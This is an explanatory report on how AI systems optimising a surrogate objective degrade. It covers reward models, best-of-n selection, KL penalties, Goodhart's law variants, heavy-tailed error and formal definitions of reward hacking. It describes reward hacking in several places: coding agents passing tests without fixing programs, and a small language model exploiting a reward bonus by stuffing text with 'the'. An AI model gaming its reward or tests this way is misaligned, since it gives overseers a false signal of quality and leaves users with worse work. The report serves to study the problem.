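# When AI systems optimise a surrogate objective: how it degrades, and how to recalibrate it against real outcomes

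## What a surrogate objective is and why AI systems are given one

A surrogate objective is a measurable quantity that developers train or select an AI system to maximise, in place of the result they want. Machine-learning papers more often call it a proxy. Common surrogates are the score of a learned reward model, the verdict of another AI model acting as judge, and a set of automated tests, which coding agents sometimes pass without fixing the program. Developers choose surrogates because most are decent guides to the result they replace, but under enough optimisation the surrogate score can keep rising after the real result has begun to get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in language models.

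The running example in this report is an invented company that uses a language model to draft replies to its customers. The company wants its customers' problems solved, and this is the true objective. It cannot observe this when a reply is drafted, so a judge model scores each draft immediately, and that score is the surrogate. Thirty days later the company finds out whether the customer's problem was solved. That finding is the outcome, which is a direct observation of the true objective or the closest available thing to one. The outcome and the true objective can differ, since a customer who gave up and stopped writing may look in the records like one whose problem was solved. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do, which for a language model means its probability distribution over possible replies to a given message.

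The company could in principle train on the 30-day results instead of using the judge, but outcomes tend to be expensive to measure, slow to arrive or impossible to observe, and often have more than one of these problems.

OpenAI uses a surrogate objective because the real one takes too much human effort to measure, according to its post on the mathematics of optimising a proxy. It would like to optimise its models for how helpful a response is, or how factually accurate a claim is, but a person has to check either one carefully, and training needs an answer for a great many responses. So people judge a sample, and OpenAI trains a reward model to predict their judgements and uses its predictions for the rest.

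In mathematical reasoning, the wait for an outcome is far shorter than 30 days, but a worked solution still has no final answer to check until its end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes outcome reward models, which estimate, at every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, the probability that it will end in the correct answer. Developers train such a model by labelling every token in a solution with the final verdict, right or wrong. As with longer delays, the surrogate provides an estimate before the result is known. Like other surrogates, it is imperfect, because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labelled entirely correct.

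The quality of a summary can't be measured directly, however much money or time is available. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The standard automatic metric, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, and the researchers considered it a rough proxy for quality. They instead hired labellers to pick the better of two summaries. On a subset of these comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers disagreed, on about a quarter of the pairs, no further measurement could settle who was right. The training optimised a model's prediction of the labellers' choices, which were a surrogate for the researchers' judgement, itself a surrogate for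 quality. A mismatch can arise at any of these steps. In an earlier project, the labellers rated the summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

Suppose the company builds its judge the way Stiennon and colleagues built theirs. It starts with a language model that can already write a passable reply. For each of thousands of customer messages, support staff read two draft replies and pick the better one (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons).

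To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, p, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the expression becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

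The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring draft a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

The reward model itself is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a message and a reply together. For each pair that the staff have judged, the training program computes

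loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller. A pair on which the model already has the chosen draft one point ahead contributes a loss of 0.31. If the chosen draft is one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the push to change the scores is correspondingly stronger. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, Lambert notes, to avoid overfitting. The recipe has lasted: *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies the same loss to small models that score how an AI tutor responds to a pupil's error.

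The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every reply's score changes no predicted preference, so the scale has no natural zero and developers have to set one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 3 from the company's judge means, at most, that the staff would probably prefer this draft to one that scored 2. It does not correspond to any particular chance that the customer's problem will get solved, and the training has so far used no 30-day outcomes.

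### Optimising a policy against the reward model

The simplest way to use the judge is best-of-n sampling. For each message, the model writes n drafts, the judge scores them, and the company sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. OpenAI reports in its post that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. However, this method needs enough computation to generate 64 answers every time somebody asks a question.

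Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely; then the cycle repeats. Stiennon and colleagues did not feed in the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the message, y the reply, π the policy in training, π₀ the policy it started from, and β how strongly drift from π₀ is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one narrow kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in its own training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy that maximises this reward on average. Under that policy, each reply's probability is its original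 probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. With β at 1, if one reply scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 55.

The logarithm in the penalty, averaged over the replies that the new policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the two policies:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over replies y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

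KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours replies that the old one seldom wrote. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In an example from OpenAI's post, the starting policy writes drafts until one falls into a chosen set, and only that draft is kept. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draft falls into the set. If that probability is one in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Researchers therefore use KL divergence as a gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a policy has been optimised for the surrogate.

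For best-of-n the standard value is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and the derivation is short. Line up all the replies that the starting policy might write from worst to best by score, and give each a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw lands anywhere on the line with equal probability, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n. At n = 1,000 this comes to 5.9 nats. That is one nat less than the cost of insisting on the top thousandth, because the best of a thousand draws lands only roughly there. The logarithm also makes best-of-n a weak lever: reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 drafts per message, which is why developers who want more pressure turn to reinforcement learning.

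Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample has only two possible replies, equally likely, one better than the other. Drawing more drafts can at most make the company certain of getting the better reply, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is a fair assumption for free-form replies a paragraph long but a poor one for yes-or-no answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is suitable for comparisons within one method but misleading across methods.

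### Goodhart's law

People have long suspected that a good indicator becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, and the best-known statement of this idea comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, as he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

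At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart argued that a pattern that has held steadily in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976, and a bibliography from the bank traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart described the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. People who treat it as a theorem give it more weight than he did.

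The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar claim independently through his work on evaluating social programmes, and did so before Goodhart, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to the test questions. Campbell puts more emphasis than Goodhart on the damage done by people with a stake in the number, which in this case affected the teaching as well as the measurement.

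The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, rather than either of them, wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article about audit in British universities, where she was discussing a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin that had put the idea in similar terms. Gao and colleagues and OpenAI's post both quote Strathern's words under Goodhart's name. The popular version is handier, but the original fits machine learning better. The company observed that, among the replies its model ordinarily wrote, drafts with high judge scores tended to solve customers' problems. That is a statistical regularity, and training the model on the judge's score puts pressure on it.

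None of these formulations says how the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, defined them more carefully, with the warning that they often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the cases where the score errs upwards.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches unusual cases, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
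- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link that made the score informative.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the fact that someone is relying on the score.

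## How picking the highest score selects for error

Suppose the company's judge model scores some drafts too high and others too low, but the errors average out to zero. The company generates 100 drafts of a message and sends the one with the highest score. That score will still be too high on average, because a draft can come first because it is good or because its score is too high, and for most winners both are partly true. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of their four variants, and unavoidable, since any inexact measure will produce it.

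### The Gaussian case

Write the score of a draft as

score = quality + noise,

where quality is how well the draft serves the true objective and noise is everything else that moves the score. Assume that both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero, and that they are independent, so that the judge's error on a draft has nothing to do with how good the draft is.

To find the quality to expect at a given score, split quality into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

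quality = k × score + remainder.

Choose k so that the remainder has no correlation with the score. The covariance of quality with the score is just Var(quality), because the noise is independent, and the variance of the score is Var(quality) + Var(noise), so k has to be the ratio of the two. Normal variables with no correlation are independent, which means that the remainder averages zero at every score. That leaves

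E[quality | score = s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

Gao and colleagues also give this formula and show that it holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, a draft's expected quality is half its score. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The winning draft's expected quality is half of that, 1.77, and the rest is noise. A perfect judge would pick a draft with an average quality of 2.51, and a random pick would average 0, so the noisy judge still achieves 71% of the possible gain. With 10 drafts, the top score averages 2.18 and the winner's expected quality is 1.09; with 1,000 drafts, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Adding drafts therefore increases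 both the winner's expected quality and the amount by which its score overstates that quality.

The formula must use the variances among drafts for the same message, because those are the drafts being compared. A judge can look reliable across a dataset because it separates easy messages from hard ones, but that doesn't help it choose between two replies to one customer. Suppose the standard deviation of the judge's noise is 0.5, and that of quality is 1 across all messages but only 0.3 within a message. The fraction is then 0.8 over the dataset but 0.26 within a message. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an extreme example, with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

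### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same effect when ranking projects by estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are each worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. This average gap between estimate and true value shrinks when the options' true values differ, but by less than the paper first reported. A later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed the gap from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

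Their Bayesian remedy treats each estimate as evidence and pulls it towards what was plausible beforehand. In the Gaussian example, this means halving every score. The same draft wins, but the company now expects 1.77 from it and gets 1.77. The correction changes the winner only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one draft scores 3.0 with a noise standard deviation of 2, perhaps because it is in a language the judge handles badly, and another scores 2.0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 0.6 and 1.6, so the company should send the second draft.

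Using several judges does not help if the company keeps only the highest score. When they all score the same draft, that score comes from the judge with the largest upward error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the same effect for an auction where ten bidders estimate the value of one item. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about one time in 500.

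Q-learning has a version of this problem that feeds on itself. In this reinforcement learning method, the system keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation, and after every step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards

reward received + γ × (highest estimate among the next actions),

where γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, and that excess goes into the new estimate, which later updates use in turn. Imagine a toy problem in which every reward is zero, there are always four actions, and each estimate carries a fresh independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of four such errors averages 1.03. With γ = 0.9, the bias b settles where b = 0.9 × (b + 1.03), at about 9.3, although everything is worth zero. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced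 in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so that luck in the choice does not carry over into the value.

The company could use that idea by having a second judge score the winning draft. The second score is an unbiased estimate if the two judges' errors are independent. Having the first judge score the draft again helps much less, because it only averages out the error that changes from one reading to the next. As *Decision System Engineering* points out, the overestimate depends on the whole error, including whatever the judge gets wrong about that draft every time.

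The theory holds up reasonably well with real models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems in which a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, tests them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The scores are noisy because there are few questions. With 16 questions, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals remained on held-out questions, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and a range of test sizes, the Gaussian fraction predicted the remaining share with an average error of 0.064, and its predictions were too high where a few rewrites were disastrous. In the first round of actual loops with 16 questions, the measured gains from the changes that the system kept were too high by 9.1 percentage points on average. This was close to the predicted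 9.0, but the predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions.

### Why Gaussian noise disappoints but does no harm

In the Gaussian formula, expected quality rises in a straight line with the score, so choosing more strictly always raises expected quality. Quality itself need not be normally distributed for this to hold. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Gaussian noise and any bounded distribution of quality, the slope at a given score equals the variance of quality among drafts with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. A variance can't be negative, so the curve may flatten but never turns down. The true score did eventually fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or a different variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

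Repeatedly keeping whichever version scores better can, however, make a system worse. If most proposed changes are harmful, and all are about equally so, the system will sometimes accept a harmful change that scored well by luck, and then another. Hu and Tang show that its real performance then drifts downwards although every accepted change appears to be a gain, even with Gaussian noise and fresh test questions each time. Choosing among drafts for one message does not accumulate errors in this way.

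### What heavy-tailed error changes

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws, log-normal distributions and Student's t are all heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. So if the judge's noise is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score is mostly due to a very large error.

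Suppose half of all drafts solve the customer's problem (quality 1) and half do not (quality 0). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a draft with score s solves the problem is f(s − 1) / (f(s − 1) + f(s)), where f is the density of the noise in the score.

| Noise | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
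| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

The Laplace distribution has exactly exponential tails, which puts it on the boundary between light and heavy tails. Past a certain point, a higher score gives no further information about quality. With Student's t, the chance peaks at about 76%, near a score of 2.3, then falls back towards the 50% that the company would get from a random draft. Gui and colleagues prove the general result that, when quality is bounded and noise is independent, the quality of the highest scorers approaches the maximum under Gaussian noise, a plateau under Laplace noise, and the overall average under heavy-tailed noise.

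Best-of-n follows the same curve because its expected quality is a weighted average of that curve, with more weight on the top scores as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the winning drafts come from the top 1% of scores. A fault in the judge that affects only that 1% can therefore spoil the selection while barely changing the judge's average accuracy, and a test with fewer drafts could miss it.

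In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 draws, giving quality twice the standard deviation of the error in most runs. With normal error, the quality of the selected draw kept rising as the number of draws increased. With log-normal or Student's t error, it rose at first, but in five of six cases began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. So a surrogate can mostly reflect quality over its ordinary range and still fail under selection pressure that a company could easily apply.

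### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) define these differences formally. They keep only the top fraction α of candidates by score and examine how the correlation between score and quality within that group changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

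With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential noise, they obtain the weak form exactly: beyond some threshold the correlation is zero and expected quality stays constant. Power-law noise produces the strong form. The reason is a peculiarity of power laws, that the further out a noise value already lies, the further it tends to overshoot. Among drafts that clear a very high bar m, a poor one needed more noise to get there than a good one did, so it tends to land further above the bar. If the density of the noise falls as x^(−β), a draft of quality g that clears the bar has an average score of

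m + (m − g) / (β − 2),

which goes down as g goes up. The best scores in the group belong to the worse drafts.

How well picking the highest score works depends on whether quality or noise has the heavier tail, not on whether the noise is heavy-tailed at all. When both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers goes to 1. The 2026 paper *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* similarly finds that, on problems with checkable answers, best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed rewards as long as the tail of the correct responses dominates.

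For thick-tailed noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough lower limit on the fraction of candidates to keep, √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is nearly half of the candidates. At 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A judge that accurate is hard to imagine, so the company is relying on its noise not being thick-tailed.

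The Gaussian case fits these definitions awkwardly. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all drafts and about 0.30 within the top 1%. The correlation continues to fall very slowly towards zero, but quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form and redefine the other two by expected quality instead of correlation. In the weak form, expected quality stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it goes to its minimum. The newer definitions seem preferable, because a low correlation among the top-scoring drafts does no harm if those drafts are all good. They also change the power-law case above from strong to weak, because quality there falls back only to its ordinary average.

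### How a KL penalty can fail

Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep a policy from exploiting the reward model, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. In that case, however high the target score and however small the KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of replies that score above t until it equals c/t. Leave the relative odds of all other replies alone. The average score goes up by roughly c or more, since a share c/t of the replies now scores at least t. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

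(c/t) × log [(c/t) / P(score > t)],

where P is the probability under the starting policy. If P shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the cost goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose P(score > t) is 1/t³ and the aim is to raise the average score by 10. With t at 1,000, the policy has to produce replies that used to occur once in a billion 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original policy is then about 0.15 nats, less than the divergence from picking the better of two drafts. With t at 100,000, the divergence drops to about 0.002 nats. Under an exponential tail, P = e^(−t), it would be about 10 nats for both values of t. With the heavy-tailed score, the policy writes as it did before in at least 99% of cases, so the average quality of its replies hardly changes, provided that quality itself has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues use the term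 "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score becomes enormous but quality is no higher than at the start.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The paper suggests that score and divergence are more likely to grow together under a fixed penalty, with some chance of real improvement. It identifies more danger in the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a set level. Its demonstration trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and adjusted the penalty towards a target divergence of 0.5 nats. The model ended up writing text stuffed with "the", and its reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap introduces its own error where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in trading.

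If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the best policy under the penalty grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

### What the independence assumption rules out

Apart from the existence result for KL penalties, nearly everything above depends on error and quality being independent, including the Gaussian formula, the pattern of rise, plateau and return, and the guarantee for light tails. Independence also limits the damage selection can do. If error has the same distribution at every level of quality, a better draft is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any score threshold. Selection may then gain nothing, but the drafts that clear the threshold can't be worse on average than drafts picked at random.

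When the error isn't independent of quality, picking the highest score can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose the judge's noise is Gaussian at every level of quality but largest for bad drafts, perhaps because an invented refund policy sounds either absurd or very helpful. Very high scores then come mainly from bad drafts, and Gui and colleagues prove that heavy selection gives worse results than random choice. This happened in their simulations with a surrogate whose rank accuracy was 0.828, so the surrogate doesn't have to be poor overall to fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, in which expected quality goes to minus infinity as selection gets heavier, even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality. The error in their case has a thicker tail where quality is lower.

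When error and quality are dependent, a lighter-tailed error can be worse than a heavier-tailed one, contrary to the usual advice. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low quality, and quality falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. A light tail is therefore reassuring only if we also know something about how error and quality are related.

### Evidence on the tails of real reward models

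Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Mixing the best one into 1% of Llama's output would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02, which is much less reward per nat than ordinary selection gives. They concluded that these reward models are consistent with light tails.

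This is decent but indirect evidence about two fairly small models. It concerns the distribution of the score, whereas the theorems concern the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, but not always. The search also covered only a negligible fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Tail heaviness is hard to measure reliably. The Hill estimator, which Kwa and colleagues used, infers it from the K most extreme values. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that a small K stays in the true tail but leaves very little data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examined scores from a toxicity classifier, and the tails looked very heavy for all four language models tested. This was an artefact of the scores being bounded between 0 and 1, and the tails were light after a transformation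 removed the bounds. Zhou also found a large difference in tail shape between two conditions in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but it shrank by a factor of about 30 when the sample grew to 30,000. A toxicity classifier is not a reward model, but tail measurements of reward models are open to the same errors.

Gui and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with checkable answers, so they could compare scores with correctness directly. Across several subjects, base models and learned reward models, they found few failures at the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. They caused one in mathematics by hiding the question from the reward model and showing it only the answer. Accuracy then peaked at 4 drafts and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. Their pools held at most 256 drafts per problem, and they stress that no pool can show what happens when n is larger than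 the pool.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, since the gap between surrogate and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder form. Tail measurements so far give that view little support at moderate pressure. However, Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under optimisation against reward models, which should not happen if error is light-tailed and independent of quality. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and quality are dependent, and that a policy that favours high-error replies also picks up features people dislike.

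## How optimisation reaches cases the surrogate does not cover

A surrogate can mislead even when its scores contain no random error. Suppose the company's judge scores replies by length, and quality depends only on length. A reply of x hundred words has quality 2x − x²/2, which rises up to 200 words and then falls as replies become bloated. The staff only compared drafts between 50 and 150 words long. If those lengths were equally common, the best straight-line fit is 0.46 + x. Within that range, its correlation with quality is 0.99 and its error never exceeds 0.09.

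| Length of reply | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 200 words | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| 300 words | 1.50 | 3.46 |
| 400 words | 0.00 | 4.46 |

A 400-word reply is worse than anything the staff saw, but the judge scores it higher than all of them. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The judge was accurate on ordinary drafts, but by picking the highest score, the company moves away from them.

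Manheim and Garrabrant divide the variant into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the model has learned too simple a version of it, as the judge did in the length example. A more flexible judge could in principle fit the curve from the same data, though the bend is so slight that it would be hard to detect among noisy human choices. In the second, a change in regime, the relationship itself is different in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was designed for. Similarly, if the company's chat window cut off every reply at 250 words, customers would miss the final instructions in longer replies, and even unlimited comparisons between short drafts would not reveal this.

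The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in reward models: outside the familiar region, superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The unfamiliar cases need not be far away. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Surrogate score |
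|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The surrogate correlates well with acceptability on ordinary output (0.88). A single random draft has an average acceptability of 0.74. Selecting the draft with the highest surrogate score out of four raises the average to 0.84, because the third output seldom appears among so few drafts. With 64 drafts, it appears 73% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so the average drops to 0.54.

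### When the surrogate omits something people value

In the length example, the judge has the relevant information but scores it wrongly. A surrogate can also leave out part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person values and a surrogate that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any attribute the surrogate includes increases the surrogate's value. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser keeps raising the surrogate towards its highest possible value.

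Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could still get a higher score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the surrogate includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

That may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the exact conditions for unlimited harm, meaning that optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the surrogate includes. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or bad (formally, the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in a counted attribute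 is worth less or requires giving up more of everything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The surrogate counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, total utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources equally into revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The surrogate rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. The final loss in total utility is modest only because the attributes cannot fall below zero in this version.

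How far the theorem applies depends on whether real attributes trade off against each other. If complete replies also tend to be accurate, the company's judge can leave out accuracy with little harm, at least until the policy can no longer make replies more complete without making them less accurate. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. It proves from five axioms that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any dimension of quality that its evaluation leaves out. It adds that the number of dimensions grows combinatorially as agents get more tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of dimensions evaluated tends to zero. However, too little effort is a much weaker conclusion than unlimited harm, and many combinations of tools may not add a new dimension of quality.

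### Why two rewards rarely agree about every policy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study when optimisation must end badly, while Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when it could, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a surrogate and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and raising the surrogate can never lower the true reward.

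"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A surrogate that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic alone, worth 1, above the bedroom and kitchen together, worth 2. A surrogate that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because whenever it prefers one set of clean rooms to another, the preferred set contains at least as many rooms.

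This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. The two-room surrogate gives 0.5 to a policy that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and 0 to a policy that always cleans only the kitchen, although their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are always hackable on any set of policies that contains an open region, unless one of the rewards is constant or they rank all the policies identically. An open region is one in which every small adjustment of the action probabilities gives another permitted policy.

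The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these discounted frequencies, each reward has a direction in which its expected value rises fastest. Unless the directions for the surrogate and the true reward coincide, some steps raise the surrogate and lower the true reward. If the angle between them is θ degrees, a step in a random direction that raises the surrogate has a θ/180 chance of lowering the true reward. At 10 degrees the chance is about one in 18, and at 80 degrees it is almost one in two. The theorem treats both surrogates alike because it establishes only whether a harmful step exists, not how likely one is.

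Considering only policies with near-maximal reward does not avoid the problem, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open regions. On a finite list of policies, any true reward has some surrogate that is unhackable and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, requiring that the visit frequencies of the listed policies not all lie on one line. The company still has no guarantee that its judge is one of these unhackable surrogates.

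The same paper extends the impossibility result to world models, the learned simulators in which some AI agents plan. It also covers the case where designers ignore small reversals in ranking. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and planning looks about 10 steps ahead, no reversal can be larger than about 100δ, where δ is the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities. At 100 steps, the limit is 10,000δ. Total reward can't exceed 10 over the shorter horizon, so the first limit is informative only if δ is below 0.1. Over the longer horizon it can't exceed 100, so δ must be below 0.01. Even so, these limits are more useful to a designer than knowing only that reversals exist.

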